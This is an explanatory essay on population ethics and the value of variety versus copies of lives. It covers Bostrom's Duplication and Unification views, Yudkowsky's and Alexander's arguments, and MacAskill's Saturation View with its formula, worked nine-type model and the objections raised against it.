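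The need for correction supports keeping values open to revision until people have good reason to trust them. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time to debate what the best society would be. Institutions would remain stable while opinions continued to change. MacAskill presents this as one possible form of viatopia, and so as an intermediate stage.

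Most of the value of learning doesn't depend on endless change. In a varied civilisation that had finished developing, children would still be born knowing nothing, and they would grow up among far more art and science than anyone could master. People with very long lives might have to forget things from time to time to keep learning. Only someone who cares about discoveries that are new to the whole civilisation would need them to continue forever, which is impossible if the supply is finite.

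A civilisation would find it difficult to know when to stop exploring, because it might have found the best way to live without being able to rule out a better one. Someone who ran every Turing machine of a given size would have a similar problem. They would eventually see the machine that runs longest before halting come to a stop, but they might never be certain that it was the one, because a machine that was still running could halt later. The civilisation could reasonably settle down in most places and leave a small part of its resources to people who wanted to keep looking. Suppose it gives them 1 per cent, and they produce nothing of value unless they find a way of life 1.2 times as good that everyone then adopts. The search is worthwhile if the chance of finding such a way of life is above about 5 per cent.

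## Whether an exact copy of a life adds anything

On the total view, the case for copying the best life a civilisation has found assumes that each new copy adds its own experiences to those of earlier copies. But suppose two computers running the music teacher's life in exactly the same way produce only one set of experiences between them. The second computer would then add no happiness, and even someone who cared only about total welfare would have no reason to build it.

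In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two conscious brains that match down to the last atom, and names the two possible views of their experience. Duplication is the view that there are two streams of experience with identical qualities. Unification is the view that there is only one stream, which both brains support. Neither view settles how many people there are, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two people might share one.

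Bostrom argues that we can't settle by convention whether an exact copy adds anything, even after we have described both brains, because the answer affects what we ought to do and what we can learn from evidence.

### Bostrom's arguments for Duplication

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Duplication, the copy would create a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. Unification implies that the copy would add no pain, so pain alone would be no reason against making it. It also implies that torturing a person would add no pain if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed in another galaxy. Bostrom finds these implications of Unification very implausible.

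Bostrom then considers the real possibility that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many planets. Random processes have some chance, however tiny, of producing a human brain in any given state, so in such a universe every possible human brain state would almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we did. If Unification were also true, every possible human experience would already exist, and nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure. He thinks we should reject a view with that consequence.

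In 2008, a mailing list contributor who signs himself Bruno called this "wishful thinking". He has a point, because a view could be depressing and still be true. But Bostrom suggests that the meaning of Duplication lies partly in its consequences for ethics and evidence, and if so, those consequences are a fair test of it. Bruno also suggests that ethics survives because some experiences can be rarer than others even if all of them occur. That requires a way to count or weigh occurrences of the same experience, but on strict Unification each experience occurs exactly once.

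Infinity is a problem for the total view even if Duplication is true. As MacAskill explains in Forethought's draft, adding a finite amount of welfare to an infinite amount leaves the sum unchanged, so on the total view ending world hunger is no better than causing a famine. Duplication implies that a famine causes more suffering, but someone who judges outcomes only by their totals needs another way to compare infinite worlds.

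Another of Bostrom's arguments concerns evidence and doesn't depend on ethics. Astronomers measure the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1 degrees instead. On Duplication, if the true figure is 2.7, correct readings are vastly more common than mistaken ones, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. On Unification, each exact experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 exists only once. There are presumably as many possible experiences of one kind as of the other, so mistaken readings would be just as common as correct ones. Since the case for an infinite universe relies on cosmological data, combining it with Unification would undermine the evidence for it.

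Bostrom also argues that Unification is counterintuitive, because it makes whether your brain adds any experience to the world depend on brains in distant galaxies or in the remote past. At 10:32 tonight your brain might enter a state that no other brain is ever in and begin to produce new experience, then stop at 10:34 when it enters a state that another brain has already been in. A defender of Unification could answer that you would notice nothing, because the experience after 10:34 exists anyway and your brain is one of those that support it. This answers the worry that you would black out, but it's still odd for events millions of light years away to determine whether pricking your finger adds a pain to the world.

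The only explicit earlier discussion Bostrom found was by Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps their matching pieces one at a time until all the matter has changed ends. If you are one of the brains, no single swap seems to move you across the table, yet by the end you are on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about where a person is. There is always a working brain at each end of the table, so on Duplication there is always an experience at each end, whichever is yours.

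### When one mind becomes two

If two identical computers have two experiences, the second experience must begin at some point while one computer is being split into two. Bostrom assumes for simplicity that a computer running the right program would be conscious, then describes how to split such a computer, starting with one of its copper wires.

1. The wire carries signals while the computer runs a mind.
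2. Someone imagines a plane running along the length of the wire, and no current happens to cross it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the imaginary plane was.
4. Someone pulls the two halves apart.

Treating every wire, memory cell and logic gate this way produces two complete computers. An imaginary plane changes nothing, and moving apart two halves that already work independently doesn't seem important either, so Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation is added. Before that, current would have flowed around a blockage in the upper half by crossing into the lower half. Afterwards, the halves would respond separately if they received different inputs.

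This has an odd consequence for a civilisation that wants as much welfare as possible. It could double the population of the music teacher's town by using insulation to split the wires of the computer that runs it, and could keep doubling it by splitting each half again until the wires were too thin to work. Nobody in the town would notice any change. Some people will take this as a reason to doubt Duplication, though a defender can say that it seems strange only because nobody has yet met a mind that can be split so easily.

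A copy can also be incomplete. Suppose an engineer doubles each logic gate but lets the signals merge again after every gate. Bostrom thinks this adds no experience, because a single gate is far too simple to have any. But if a large enough section of circuitry stays separate for long enough, it could support an experience by itself, and that part of the mind's experience would then exist twice. For example, the music teacher's experience of one afternoon might exist twice, while the experience of childhood exists only once.

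Bostrom's other kind of partial copy runs on a computer with unreliable parts that, by luck, all behave correctly during one run. If the parts are almost perfectly reliable, the computer is surely running the program, but if they are pure noise, it is only producing a pattern that happens to look like the program. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience vanishes suddenly somewhere between these cases, so he concludes that its quantity falls gradually as the parts become less reliable. A system could have 0.85 of a mind, and a pain could shrink from 1 unit to 0.3 without feeling any different. He says there would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. On this account, a billion copies running on such hardware at 0.85 each would amount to 850 million lives.

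### If everyone already exists somewhere

Yudkowsky (2008), in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, also starts from a universe large enough to contain every possible person, but says that realising this made him care much less about creating lots of people and much more about the welfare of those already alive. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that, if space is infinite, an exact duplicate of you exists on average no more than 10^(10^29) metres away. On his view, a child we decide not to create still exists somewhere else, so our decision affects only how many of its copies are born in our region and what kind of life they have here.

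To test the idea, Yudkowsky supposes that 999 babies are born in happy regions for every one born in an unhappy region. The happy regions could instead create ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. About 99.99 per cent of babies would then be somewhat happy, instead of 99.9 per cent being very happy. The total quality of life in the happy regions would be the same either way, but he prefers the smaller, happier population. He feels the same about himself, because there are already plenty of copies of him and he would like as many of them as possible to be happy.

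This differs from Unification because someone who wants most copies of a person to be happy has to count the copies, or at least give them some weight. On strict Unification, each possible happy life and each possible unhappy life would exist once, and nobody could change the proportions. Yudkowsky leaves open whether several runs of exactly the same process are several people, and describes himself as "stupid with respect to anthropics", the study of how to reason about one's place among many observers.

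A reader asks how anything we do could matter if every possible mind exists and existing once is all that counts. The same reader suggests that minds might exist to different degrees, and Yudkowsky replies that he calls this degree "reality-fluid" to remind himself how confused he is about it. Another reader points out that if we care only about improving the proportion of happy copies of each being, we should focus on rare, exotic beings, because a few happy copies would change their proportions a lot. This policy would neglect almost everyone alive today, since they are probably common, and that is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wants.

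Yudkowsky's argument weakens the case for both futures. If the music teacher already has countless copies, building more in every galaxy seems less urgent. But Yudkowsky adds that he also worries less about creating diversity in a universe that large, because other civilisations will produce the people we don't. The same reasoning applies to MacAskill's wonderful moment that nobody experiences, because in a universe that contains every possible experience, someone has that moment whatever we do.

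### A billion copies of one life

In Scott Alexander's story *Answer to Job* (2015), Job asks God why He didn't create a perfectly just and happy universe. God says that He did, but that creating it again would add no happiness, because two people with identical experiences are just one person. Job suggests changing a tiny detail, such as giving one universe a cubic sun, but God has done that too. After using up every variation of the perfect universe, God created worlds with a little evil, and eventually worlds like Job's, which contain a great deal of evil but still more happiness than suffering. He created Job's world because it adds people who don't exist in any of the better ones.

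MacAskill reads the story as Unification combined with the total view. To calculate the effect on the total, suppose a billion computers each run a life that lasts ninety years, or about 789,000 hours, with welfare of 80 spread evenly over that time.

| The billion lives | Total on Unification | Total on Duplication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact copies | 80 | 80 billion |
| Each differs from all the others for one hour, and is otherwise the same | About 101,000 | 80 billion |
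| Each differs from all the others in a trivial detail throughout | 80 billion | 80 billion |

The middle row applies Unification hour by hour. The shared hours count once, while the billion versions of the one hour that differs each count separately. If that hour left memories that affected all later experience, the total would be higher. Someone who applied Unification to whole lives would count all billion in full, because no two are exactly the same.

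Very little variety is needed to reach the last row. Thirty features of experience that can each take two forms, such as a slightly warmer or cooler shade of white, give 2^30 combinations, or just over a billion. If a civilisation gave each copy of the music teacher a different combination, every copy would count in full under Unification, even if they all taught the same lessons and told the same jokes.

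This is why MacAskill, replying to Forethought's readers, says that Unification misses the value of variety. He tried for some time to base his own theory on Unification and still thinks this is possible, but it would not capture his original objection to a monoculture. He also thinks Unification undervalues exact copies, since two identical people in bliss seem to him a lot better than one.

Defenders of Unification would contradict themselves if they tried to exclude trivial changes by counting two experiences as one whenever nobody could tell them apart. In a series of a hundred shades of white, nobody may be able to distinguish any shade from the next, yet the first and last may be obviously different. If each neighbouring pair counts as one experience, then all hundred count as one, including the two that anyone could tell apart. A theory in which lives add less the more similar they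 are would avoid this problem, but it would no longer be a claim about how many experiences exist.

MacAskill's complaint is therefore a reason not to use Unification to argue for variety, but it isn't evidence that Unification is false. Bostrom asks how many experiences there are, and the answer doesn't have to match anyone's view of which futures are worth having.

### Which uniform futures contain exact copies

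Exact copies would be hard to keep identical. Suppose the music teacher meets a copy of herself in an ordinary room. One faces the window and the other faces the door, so their experiences differ at once, and they differ more when one speaks and the other listens. They could remain identical only if the room were symmetrical enough for each to see exactly what the other saw. They would then start every sentence at the same moment and could never answer each other.

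Copies who live together would therefore soon be only near copies. Two whole towns or planets could remain exact copies of each other under conditions that Bostrom describes. Both must start from the same state and run the same program on reliable computers, and the program must include the people's surroundings as well as their minds.

The worlds would also have to be isolated from each other, or receive exactly the same messages at the same point in their histories. If neighbouring towns exchanged news, a town at the edge of the settled region would hear from fewer neighbours than one in the middle, and the two would no longer match. Biological copies, such as the colonists in Livermore's Identical Plan, would diverge even without contact, because their weather and accidents would differ.

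The dispute greatly affects the value of the extreme grade of the Uniform future, in which isolated worlds run identically. Suppose the music teacher's town has 10,000 people with an average welfare of 80, and a civilisation runs it a trillion times. Total welfare is 800 quadrillion on Duplication but only 800,000 on Unification, the same as for one town. Two completely different towns of the same size with an average of 79 would have a total of 1,580,000, which on Unification is nearly twice as good as the trillion copies. A supporter of the total view who accepts Unification should therefore object to exact copying as a huge waste of resources, even without valuing variety for its own sake.

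Unification doesn't support the same objection to the milder grades, because it counts nearly all the experiences of near copies in full, and people as varied as those alive today differ from each other even more than near copies do. Settling the dispute also wouldn't show that minds outside the human range would be better, because a trillion slightly different music teachers would have a trillion sets of experiences on either view.

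Even a civilisation that wanted a Uniform future of isolated worlds might not need to settle the dispute. If it gives Unification a 10 per cent chance of being true, a billion exact copies of a life with welfare 80 have an expected total of about 72 billion. If trivial changes throughout each life lowered its welfare to 79.9, the total would be 79.9 billion whether or not Unification is true. The civilisation should therefore make the changes, and it could still fill the galaxies with people who were almost exactly alike.

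## A theory in which each further copy adds less

In April 2026 MacAskill published a draft theory he calls the Saturation View. He is developing it with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and the Forethought draft is a quick first version of a paper they plan to write together. On this view, how much an experience adds to the world depends on its welfare and on how many very similar experiences there are. The second instance of a wonderful experience adds almost as much as the first, but after enough repetitions the next one adds hardly anything. Near copies have much the same effect as exact copies, so changing a shade of white would do almost nothing to make a copy more valuable.

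### A map of possible experiences

MacAskill compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel with an array of tiny lights above it. Each point on the wheel is a type of experience, and similar types lie close together. Similarity might depend on how an experience feels (such as awe or cosiness), how complex it is, which senses it involves, what it is about, and how it builds or fades. Welfare is not part of the type, so enjoying an experience more does not make it a different type.

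In an empty universe the wheel is dark. Each good experience adds current to the light for its own type and to the lights nearby. Adding more current to the same lights makes them brighter, but by less each time, and no point can reach its maximum brightness. The music teacher's delight at a pupil's success lights up one small area. Her copies' delight lights up the same area, as does the delight of a near copy with different wallpaper. A feeling that nobody has had before lights up a dark area. Bad experiences light a second wheel in the same way, and by default MacAskill subtracts its brightness from that of the first.

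His formula for the value *V* of a world has two steps:

*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *f*(*uᵢ*) σ(*tᵢ*, *s*)

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | Any point on the map, which is one type of experience |
| *tᵢ* and *uᵢ* | The type of a particular experience, and its welfare |
| *f*(*uᵢ*) | How much intensity the experience contributes, which in the simplest version is just its welfare |
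| σ(*tᵢ*, *s*) | The fraction of that intensity that reaches *s*: 1 at the experience's own type, less further away, and 0 beyond a certain distance |
| *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) | The total intensity at *s* from good experiences, and from bad ones |
| φ | The saturation function, which turns intensity into brightness. It rises from 0 towards 1, but ever more slowly |
| *C*(*s*) | The most value available at *s* |
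| d*μ*(*s*) | The size of each small part of the map |

The first step calculates how much good welfare there is at and around each type. The second converts these amounts into brightness, multiplies the brightness at each point by the value available there, and adds up the results over the whole map. It then subtracts the corresponding total for bad experiences.

MacAskill prefers to apply the formula to experiences, not to whole lives. Applied to lives, it would recommend helping people with very unusual lives ahead of people with common ones, even if the people with common lives were worse off and would benefit more. Applying it to experiences also makes the theory somewhat more favourable to copying. The music teacher's ninety years contain many types of experience, so copies of her whole life would cover far more types than copies of one blissful moment, and copies of her whole town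 would cover more still.

### A model with nine types

The draft includes a simplified model with nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is for experiences with almost no welfare, good or bad. An experience of any other type divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, so a type in a corner reaches four cells and a type on an edge reaches six. The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), so a cell with intensity 1 has brightness 0.5 and a cell with intensity 3 has brightness 0.75. The value of the world is the sum of the brightness of the nine cells.

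Suppose a world has 36 units of welfare, all from one edge type. Each of six cells receives 6 units and has a brightness of 6/7, so the world's value is 6 × 6/7, or about 5.14.

If the same 36 units instead come equally from the eight outer types, each type contributes 4.5. Each corner type sends 1.125 units to each of its four cells, and each edge type sends 0.75 to each of its six. The results are as follows.

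1. The centre cell receives 7.5 units and has a brightness of about 0.882.
2. Each of the four edge cells receives 4.5 units and has a brightness of about 0.818.
3. Each of the four corner cells receives 2.625 units and has a brightness of about 0.724.
4. The total is 0.882 + 4 × 0.818 + 4 × 0.724, or about 7.05.

The varied world is better, although both worlds have the same total welfare. Doubling the uniform world's welfare raises its value only to 5.54. Its value can never reach 6, because the uniform world lights only six cells and the brightness of each stays below 1. A varied world with just 20 units of welfare has a value of about 6.04, so it is better than a uniform world with any amount of welfare.

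With much less welfare the result is different.

| Total welfare | All from one edge type | One edge type, with welfare doubled | Equally from eight types |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.36 | 0.340 | 0.643 | 0.344 |
| 3.6 | 2.25 | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| 36 | 5.14 | 5.54 | 7.05 |
| 360 | 5.90 | 5.95 | 8.75 |

In the top row, variety raises the value by little more than 1 per cent, while doubling the welfare raises it by nearly 90 per cent. Each cell contains so little welfare that any addition counts nearly in full, because *x*/(*x* + 1) is almost equal to *x* when *x* is small. The theory therefore almost agrees with the total view. In the bottom row, the cells that each world reaches are close to their maximum value, so the world's value depends mostly on how many cells it reaches.

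The same is true when a civilisation has to divide its resources. In the earlier allocation example, life A yielded 10 points of welfare per unit and life B yielded 9, and on the total view all 1,000 units went to A. Suppose A and B light up separate areas of equal size, and an area reaches half its maximum brightness when it has *K* points of welfare, so that φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *K*). If *K* is 1,000, the best division gives about 490 units to A and 510 to B. B gets slightly more because its area needs more resources to reach the same brightness. If *K* is a million, every unit should go to A, as on the total view.

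Whether the Saturation View condemns a Uniform future depends on how many repetitions it takes to saturate an area, which nobody knows. MacAskill favours "soft saturation", on which repetitions count almost in full until there are very many of them. He hopes that the total view, like Newton's physics, is about right in normal circumstances and fails only in extreme ones. He supposes, for illustration, that an area might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its maximum. A trillion copies of the music teacher's town would then be far short of the halfway point, and their total welfare could easily make them better than a varied civilisation that did slightly less well.

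### Why other people's lives start to matter

Separability is the principle that people unaffected by a choice can't change which option is better. Any theory that values variety has to reject it, because variety depends on how lives differ from one another. Suppose someone can create either a copy of a music teacher, with welfare 80, or a person of a new kind, with welfare 79. In an otherwise empty universe, creating the teacher adds slightly more value. If enough copies of her already exist, creating the new person adds more. The existing copies are equally well off either way, but their existence changes which option is better.

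In *Value Holism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell challenges the assumption that a part's contribution to the whole depends only on what the part is like in itself. He calls this assumption "value atomism".

Giving up Separability is a real cost. It seems strange that a decision about whom to create should depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were, or on what is happening in a distant galaxy. But most rivals of the total view also pay this cost. MacAskill cites a proof by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, only critical-level views satisfy Separability. (The total view is the critical-level view whose level is zero.)

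The failure is milder on the Saturation View than on the average view. On the average view, almost everyone's welfare is relevant to whether a new person improves the world. If *n* people have average welfare *c*, adding someone with welfare *u* changes the average by (*u* − *c*)/(*n* + 1), which is positive only if *u* is above *c*. On the Saturation View, other people's welfare is relevant only if their experiences are similar enough to the new person's to light the same areas. MacAskill calls the area lit by a population its footprint. If two populations' footprints don't overlap, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values.

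MacAskill expects each experience to light only a tiny part of the map. If one experience can light at most a trillion-trillionth of it, a billion experiences can light at most a thousand-trillionth. Aliens with quite different minds would therefore not change the value of human lives. Ancient Egyptians are a harder case, because they too ate bread and fell in love, and the parts of the map they lit presumably overlap with ours. The theory relies on soft saturation to keep the effect of this overlap small. MacAskill adds that if someone had already created trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society, it would seem quite natural to take them into account before making another.

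A commenter on Forethought's forum summary accepts that the effect is small in ordinary situations, but replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also requires enormous populations. If objections involving very large numbers count against the total view, they also count against MacAskill's theory. The commenter adds that the value of our actions could depend on distant aliens whose experiences we cannot discover. This criticism is fair here, because a civilisation that filled galaxies with people would be large enough for the existence of aliens to start affecting the value of its actions.

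Theories that violate Separability can also come to resemble theories that satisfy it. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, the average view and variable value theories converge on a critical-level view whose critical level is the average welfare in that population. Such theories value a small group of new people more if they are happier than the background population, but not if they are merely different from it. The Saturation View also becomes nearly additive when the new group is small compared with what already exists, but it still gives less weight to welfare in a bright area than in a dark one, so it continues to favour new kinds of life in a large universe.

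An infinite universe poses another problem for the Saturation View. If the universe already contains infinitely many experiences of every type, the whole map may be at its maximum, and nothing anyone does can make the world better. A commenter on MacAskill's replies to Forethought's readers thinks this is worse than the paralysis that affects the total view, because a defender of the total view can still call a local change good in itself, whereas on the Saturation View the change's value depends on everything else that exists.

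MacAskill concedes that the universe may be like this. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another good experience always adds something. In a fully lit area it would add only an infinitesimal amount, but that would be enough to break a tie. A civilisation unsure whether it lived in such a universe could also act as if it did not, since its choices would make more than an infinitesimal difference only in that case.

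### The Repugnant Conclusion and tiny chances

MacAskill presents the theory as a solution to several problems, including two that at first seem unrelated to copying. One is the total view's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a world of excellent lives. In the nine-type model, experiences with very little welfare can light only the centre cell, so their total value is always below 1, however many there are. An excellent and varied world can have a value close to 9.

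The usual argument for the Repugnant Conclusion starts with excellent lives, adds a vast number of barely good ones, and then replaces everyone with people who all have equally good lives, better than the previous average but still barely good. MacAskill accepts the addition as long as it leaves the types of the existing lives unchanged. He rejects the replacement because it removes every type of experience that exists only in excellent lives.

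This solution assumes that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the map, which MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. Another commenter on Forethought's forum summary calls this assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, may not exist in a barely good form, while there is no obvious reason to expect many types that exist only in that form. He also argues that the map is supposed to represent variety worth having, and that the repugnance of the conclusion is itself evidence that barely good lives don't have much of it. This second answer makes the theory consistent with the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant, but it can't independently support that intuition.

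The other problem is fanaticism. On the total view, if people maximise expected value, a tiny chance of a large enough amount of welfare is better than a guaranteed excellent outcome. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of 37 million units is better than 36 units for sure. In the nine-type model, no outcome can be worth as much as 9, so a gamble between a better world and nothing must have more than a 78 per cent chance of success to be better than a guaranteed world worth 7.05.

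Multiplying welfare by ten seems worth a 0.1 per cent risk of getting nothing. After 50,000 such trades, however, the chance of getting anything is below one in a sextillion. On MacAskill's theory, another trade would not be worth the risk once the best outcome already contains nearly every valuable type in abundance, because ten times as much welfare would then add very little value.

### When suffering becomes cheap

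If repeated joy adds less and less value, repeated suffering may also subtract less and less. In the nine-type model, 400 units of suffering, all of one corner type, subtract about 3.96 from the value of a world. Another 400 units of the same suffering subtract only about 0.02 more. A single good experience with welfare 0.03, in a world with no other joys, would outweigh the second 400 units. Those units are just as bad for the victims as the first 400, which makes this conclusion very hard to accept. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view.

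A related problem arises with lives in which great joy and great suffering almost cancel out. A commenter on Forethought's forum post argues that such lives could be as complex and varied as excellent ones, so the theory could still rank a vast number of them above a smaller population in bliss. In the nine-type model, this can happen even when the suffering isn't varied. Suppose a population has 360 units of joy, spread equally over eight types, and 359.9 units of suffering, all of one corner type. The joy is worth 8.75 and the suffering subtracts 3.96, leaving about 4.80. A population with no suffering and 10 units of joy, spread over the same eight types, is worth only about 4.58.

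MacAskill accepts that if the theory applies to experiences, large numbers of such "rollercoaster" lives could be better than excellent ones. He doesn't find this repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do. But if one type of suffering affects only a tiny part of a much larger map, as he proposes, the misery in the example would subtract almost nothing, which seems a good deal worse than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion.

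An obvious remedy is to apply saturation only to good experiences and count all suffering in full, however common it is. This would limit how good a world could be but not how bad, so enough lives barely worse than nothing would outweigh any amount of bliss. Tiny chances of enormous suffering could also dominate every decision. As Cosmos Institute points out, MacAskill must either cap suffering, so that a billion tortured lives may count as just as bad as a trillion, or leave it uncapped, which brings back the gambles he wanted to avoid.

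He replies that any theory with a limit on badness has similar consequences. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is empty and that it already contains enormous suffering. You can do nothing, or you can act, which adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. On any such theory, acting has the higher expected value if the existing suffering is large enough. So it seems people must accept that adding a lot of suffering can count for very little, accept fanaticism, or stop maximising expected value.

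This shows that the problem is not unique to the Saturation View, but it doesn't make the conclusion easier to believe. MacAskill also suggests setting the limit on badness so high that further suffering would count for little only once there was already an astronomical amount of it. That would help with present-day decisions but less with the settlement of galaxies, where mistakes could cause suffering on that scale.

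He is unsure whether varied suffering is worse than repeated suffering, but he has a weak intuition that a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than one with many copies of the first hell's worst-off inhabitant. Readers who disagree could treat all suffering as a single type. But if badness has a limit, new kinds of suffering would then eventually add little badness, as familiar kinds would.

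None of this directly affects a comparison between two futures where all lives go well. But a civilisation that adopted the theory would also have to apply it to choices that might cause suffering, where it would have good reason to hesitate.

### New trifles and familiar lives

The theory can also give great weight to small new pleasures. Take a larger version of the grid in which one type of bliss has already contributed 600 units of welfare to its six cells. Another 600 units of that bliss would add about 0.030 to the value of the world. The first taste of a new sweet, with welfare of only 0.04, would add more, about 0.040, if it lit six dark cells elsewhere. Critics find it absurd that one person's sweet could matter more than many happy lives.

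MacAskill accepts that no fixed benefit, however large, is always enough to outweigh a small harm, because close to the maximum hardly any value is left to gain. He argues that a large benefit still outweighs a small harm when the benefit falls in a dark enough area, which on soft saturation would include nearly every situation anyone has faced. A supporter could also deny that the sweet is very novel. If its taste is close to thousands of familiar ones, it would light an area that was already bright.

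A similar worry is that the theory could favour inequality. Suppose a billion people have equal, moderately good lives and there is one extra unit of resources. Using it to create the world's only wealthy tycoon might be better than sharing it out. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the tycoon has new kinds of experience and not just more welfare. If the kinds of experience stay the same, inequality never improves the world on his view. He compares the tycoon to great art. Anyone who values art for its own sake may prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal world without it.

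These replies limit the problem but don't remove it. The theory could still favour leaving existing people worse off because too many others have had lives like theirs. As in the choice between eleven identical people and ten different ones, a person could use the theory to decide whom to create and a more ordinary principle to decide whom to help. But MacAskill offers the theory as a general account of which outcomes are better.

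### Who decides what counts as different?

A violinist's joy in playing a sonata and a mathematician's joy in finding a proof are far apart if similarity depends mainly on what an experience is about, but they may be close if it depends on the feeling of concentration followed by relief. A population of violinists and mathematicians covers two areas of the range of possible experiences on the first measure, and little more than one on the second. The formula uses the distances between types but doesn't determine them.

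Cosmos Institute objects that MacAskill fits the map to his own intuitions and then presents the result of the calculation as an answer. MacAskill is explicit that he treats distance, reach and the value available at each point as parts of a moral theory, to be adjusted until the theory's implications seem right. He leaves open whether anyone could base them on an independent idea of similarity. Moral theories often require this kind of adjustment; defenders of a critical-level view, for example, also have to choose the level.

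The difficulty with the Saturation View is how much there is to choose. It needs a distance between every pair of types and a maximum value for every part of the map, whereas a critical level is one number. Two people could accept the whole formula and still disagree about whether a given future was nearly perfect or nearly worthless. MacAskill's draft shows only that a precise theory can value variety without treating exact copies as worthless.

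### Why there should be a ceiling

A preference for variety requires that further copies add less and less, but not that their total value has a limit. The natural logarithm of *x* + 1, for example, rises ever more slowly but has no upper bound. If it replaces *x*/(*x* + 1) in the nine-type model, 36 units of varied welfare are still better than 36 units from one edge type, but a uniform world can now match the varied one with about 57 units.

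MacAskill gives two reasons for a ceiling. The first is that there are only so many valuable kinds of experience. This can't be the whole explanation, because someone could accept it and still think that the value of each kind can grow without limit. The second is the intuition that some excellent and varied worlds are better than any number of replicas of a single good experience. This intuition requires a limit on the value of replicas, but it is a much stronger claim than the original preference for Variety over a Homogeneity of the same size.

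MacAskill also assumes that the maximum for the whole map is finite, because a limit at each point is not enough to avoid fanaticism. If there were infinitely many types and each could add the same amount, a sufficiently varied world could have any value, and a tiny chance of it could again outweigh a certainty of something excellent. His responses to fanaticism and the Repugnant Conclusion rely on these limits, so someone who doubts them has less reason to adopt his theory in particular.

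A civilisation with galaxies to fill could have a strong reason to prefer variety even if further copies could add value without limit. Under the logarithmic function, a uniform world needs about 57 units of welfare to match 36 varied ones, but about 1,430 to match 360. Copies would therefore have to produce 1.6 times as much welfare from the same resources at the smaller scale, and nearly four times as much at the larger one.

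## How much value a future of present-day people would hold

Someone could be sure that the Developing future is better than the Uniform one without knowing whether it is slightly better or a billion times better. The size of the gap determines how much risk is worth taking to reach the better future.

Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger have proposed a scale for sorting long-term futures. In the table, "reachable space" means everything people could get to before the expansion of the universe or the defended border of an alien civilisation stopped them.

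| Outcome | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 per cent of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with computers that run "glorious merely-human civilizations" |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling reachable space with computers that run lives like those of typical, fairly happy people of 2022 |
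| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

A universe of lives like the music teacher's would rank at the very bottom of Pretty Good. The glorious civilisations would rank at the bottom of Weak Utopia. Their inhabitants would still be human, but they would be better protected, live more satisfying lives and suffer far fewer bad things for no reason. Both futures rank above an empty universe and below the best one.

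The scale specifies how good the lives are, but not whether any are copies. A universe of identical towns could therefore be Pretty Good to someone who thinks repetition doesn't reduce value, but might be Conscious Meh to someone who thinks it destroys most of it. When a reader asked whose idea of value the categories were based on, the answer was that people should use their own. The categories are only ranked, so a Pretty Good future might be 90 per cent as good as the best one or a billionth as good.

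### Measuring the gap

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series on the long-term future, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles to put numbers on such gaps. They give extinction a value of 0 and give a value of 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. In the earlier calculation, a successful developing future was *k* times as good as a safe one. If success meant the best feasible future, the safe one would have a value of 1/*k*.

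They apply this measure to what they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

Common-sense utopia is varied and changes over time, but most people could imagine it without supposing any new kind of mind. It is confined to the solar system, so it is much smaller than the universes on Soares and Bensinger's scale.

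Many people would probably say that common-sense utopia is more than half as good as the best feasible future. If it is less than half as good, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit it is not intuitively obvious that the coin toss is better, but they conclude that most plausible moral views imply something like this.

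One of their reasons is that a future can have a serious flaw that nobody living in it notices. A small civilisation might leave billions of galaxies empty, and its citizens would not miss the people who could have lived there. Its citizens might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. A society that devotes its resources to achievement and friendship could be wasting most of those resources if only conscious experience matters, while a society of blissful machines could be wasting even more if achievement and friendship matter too.

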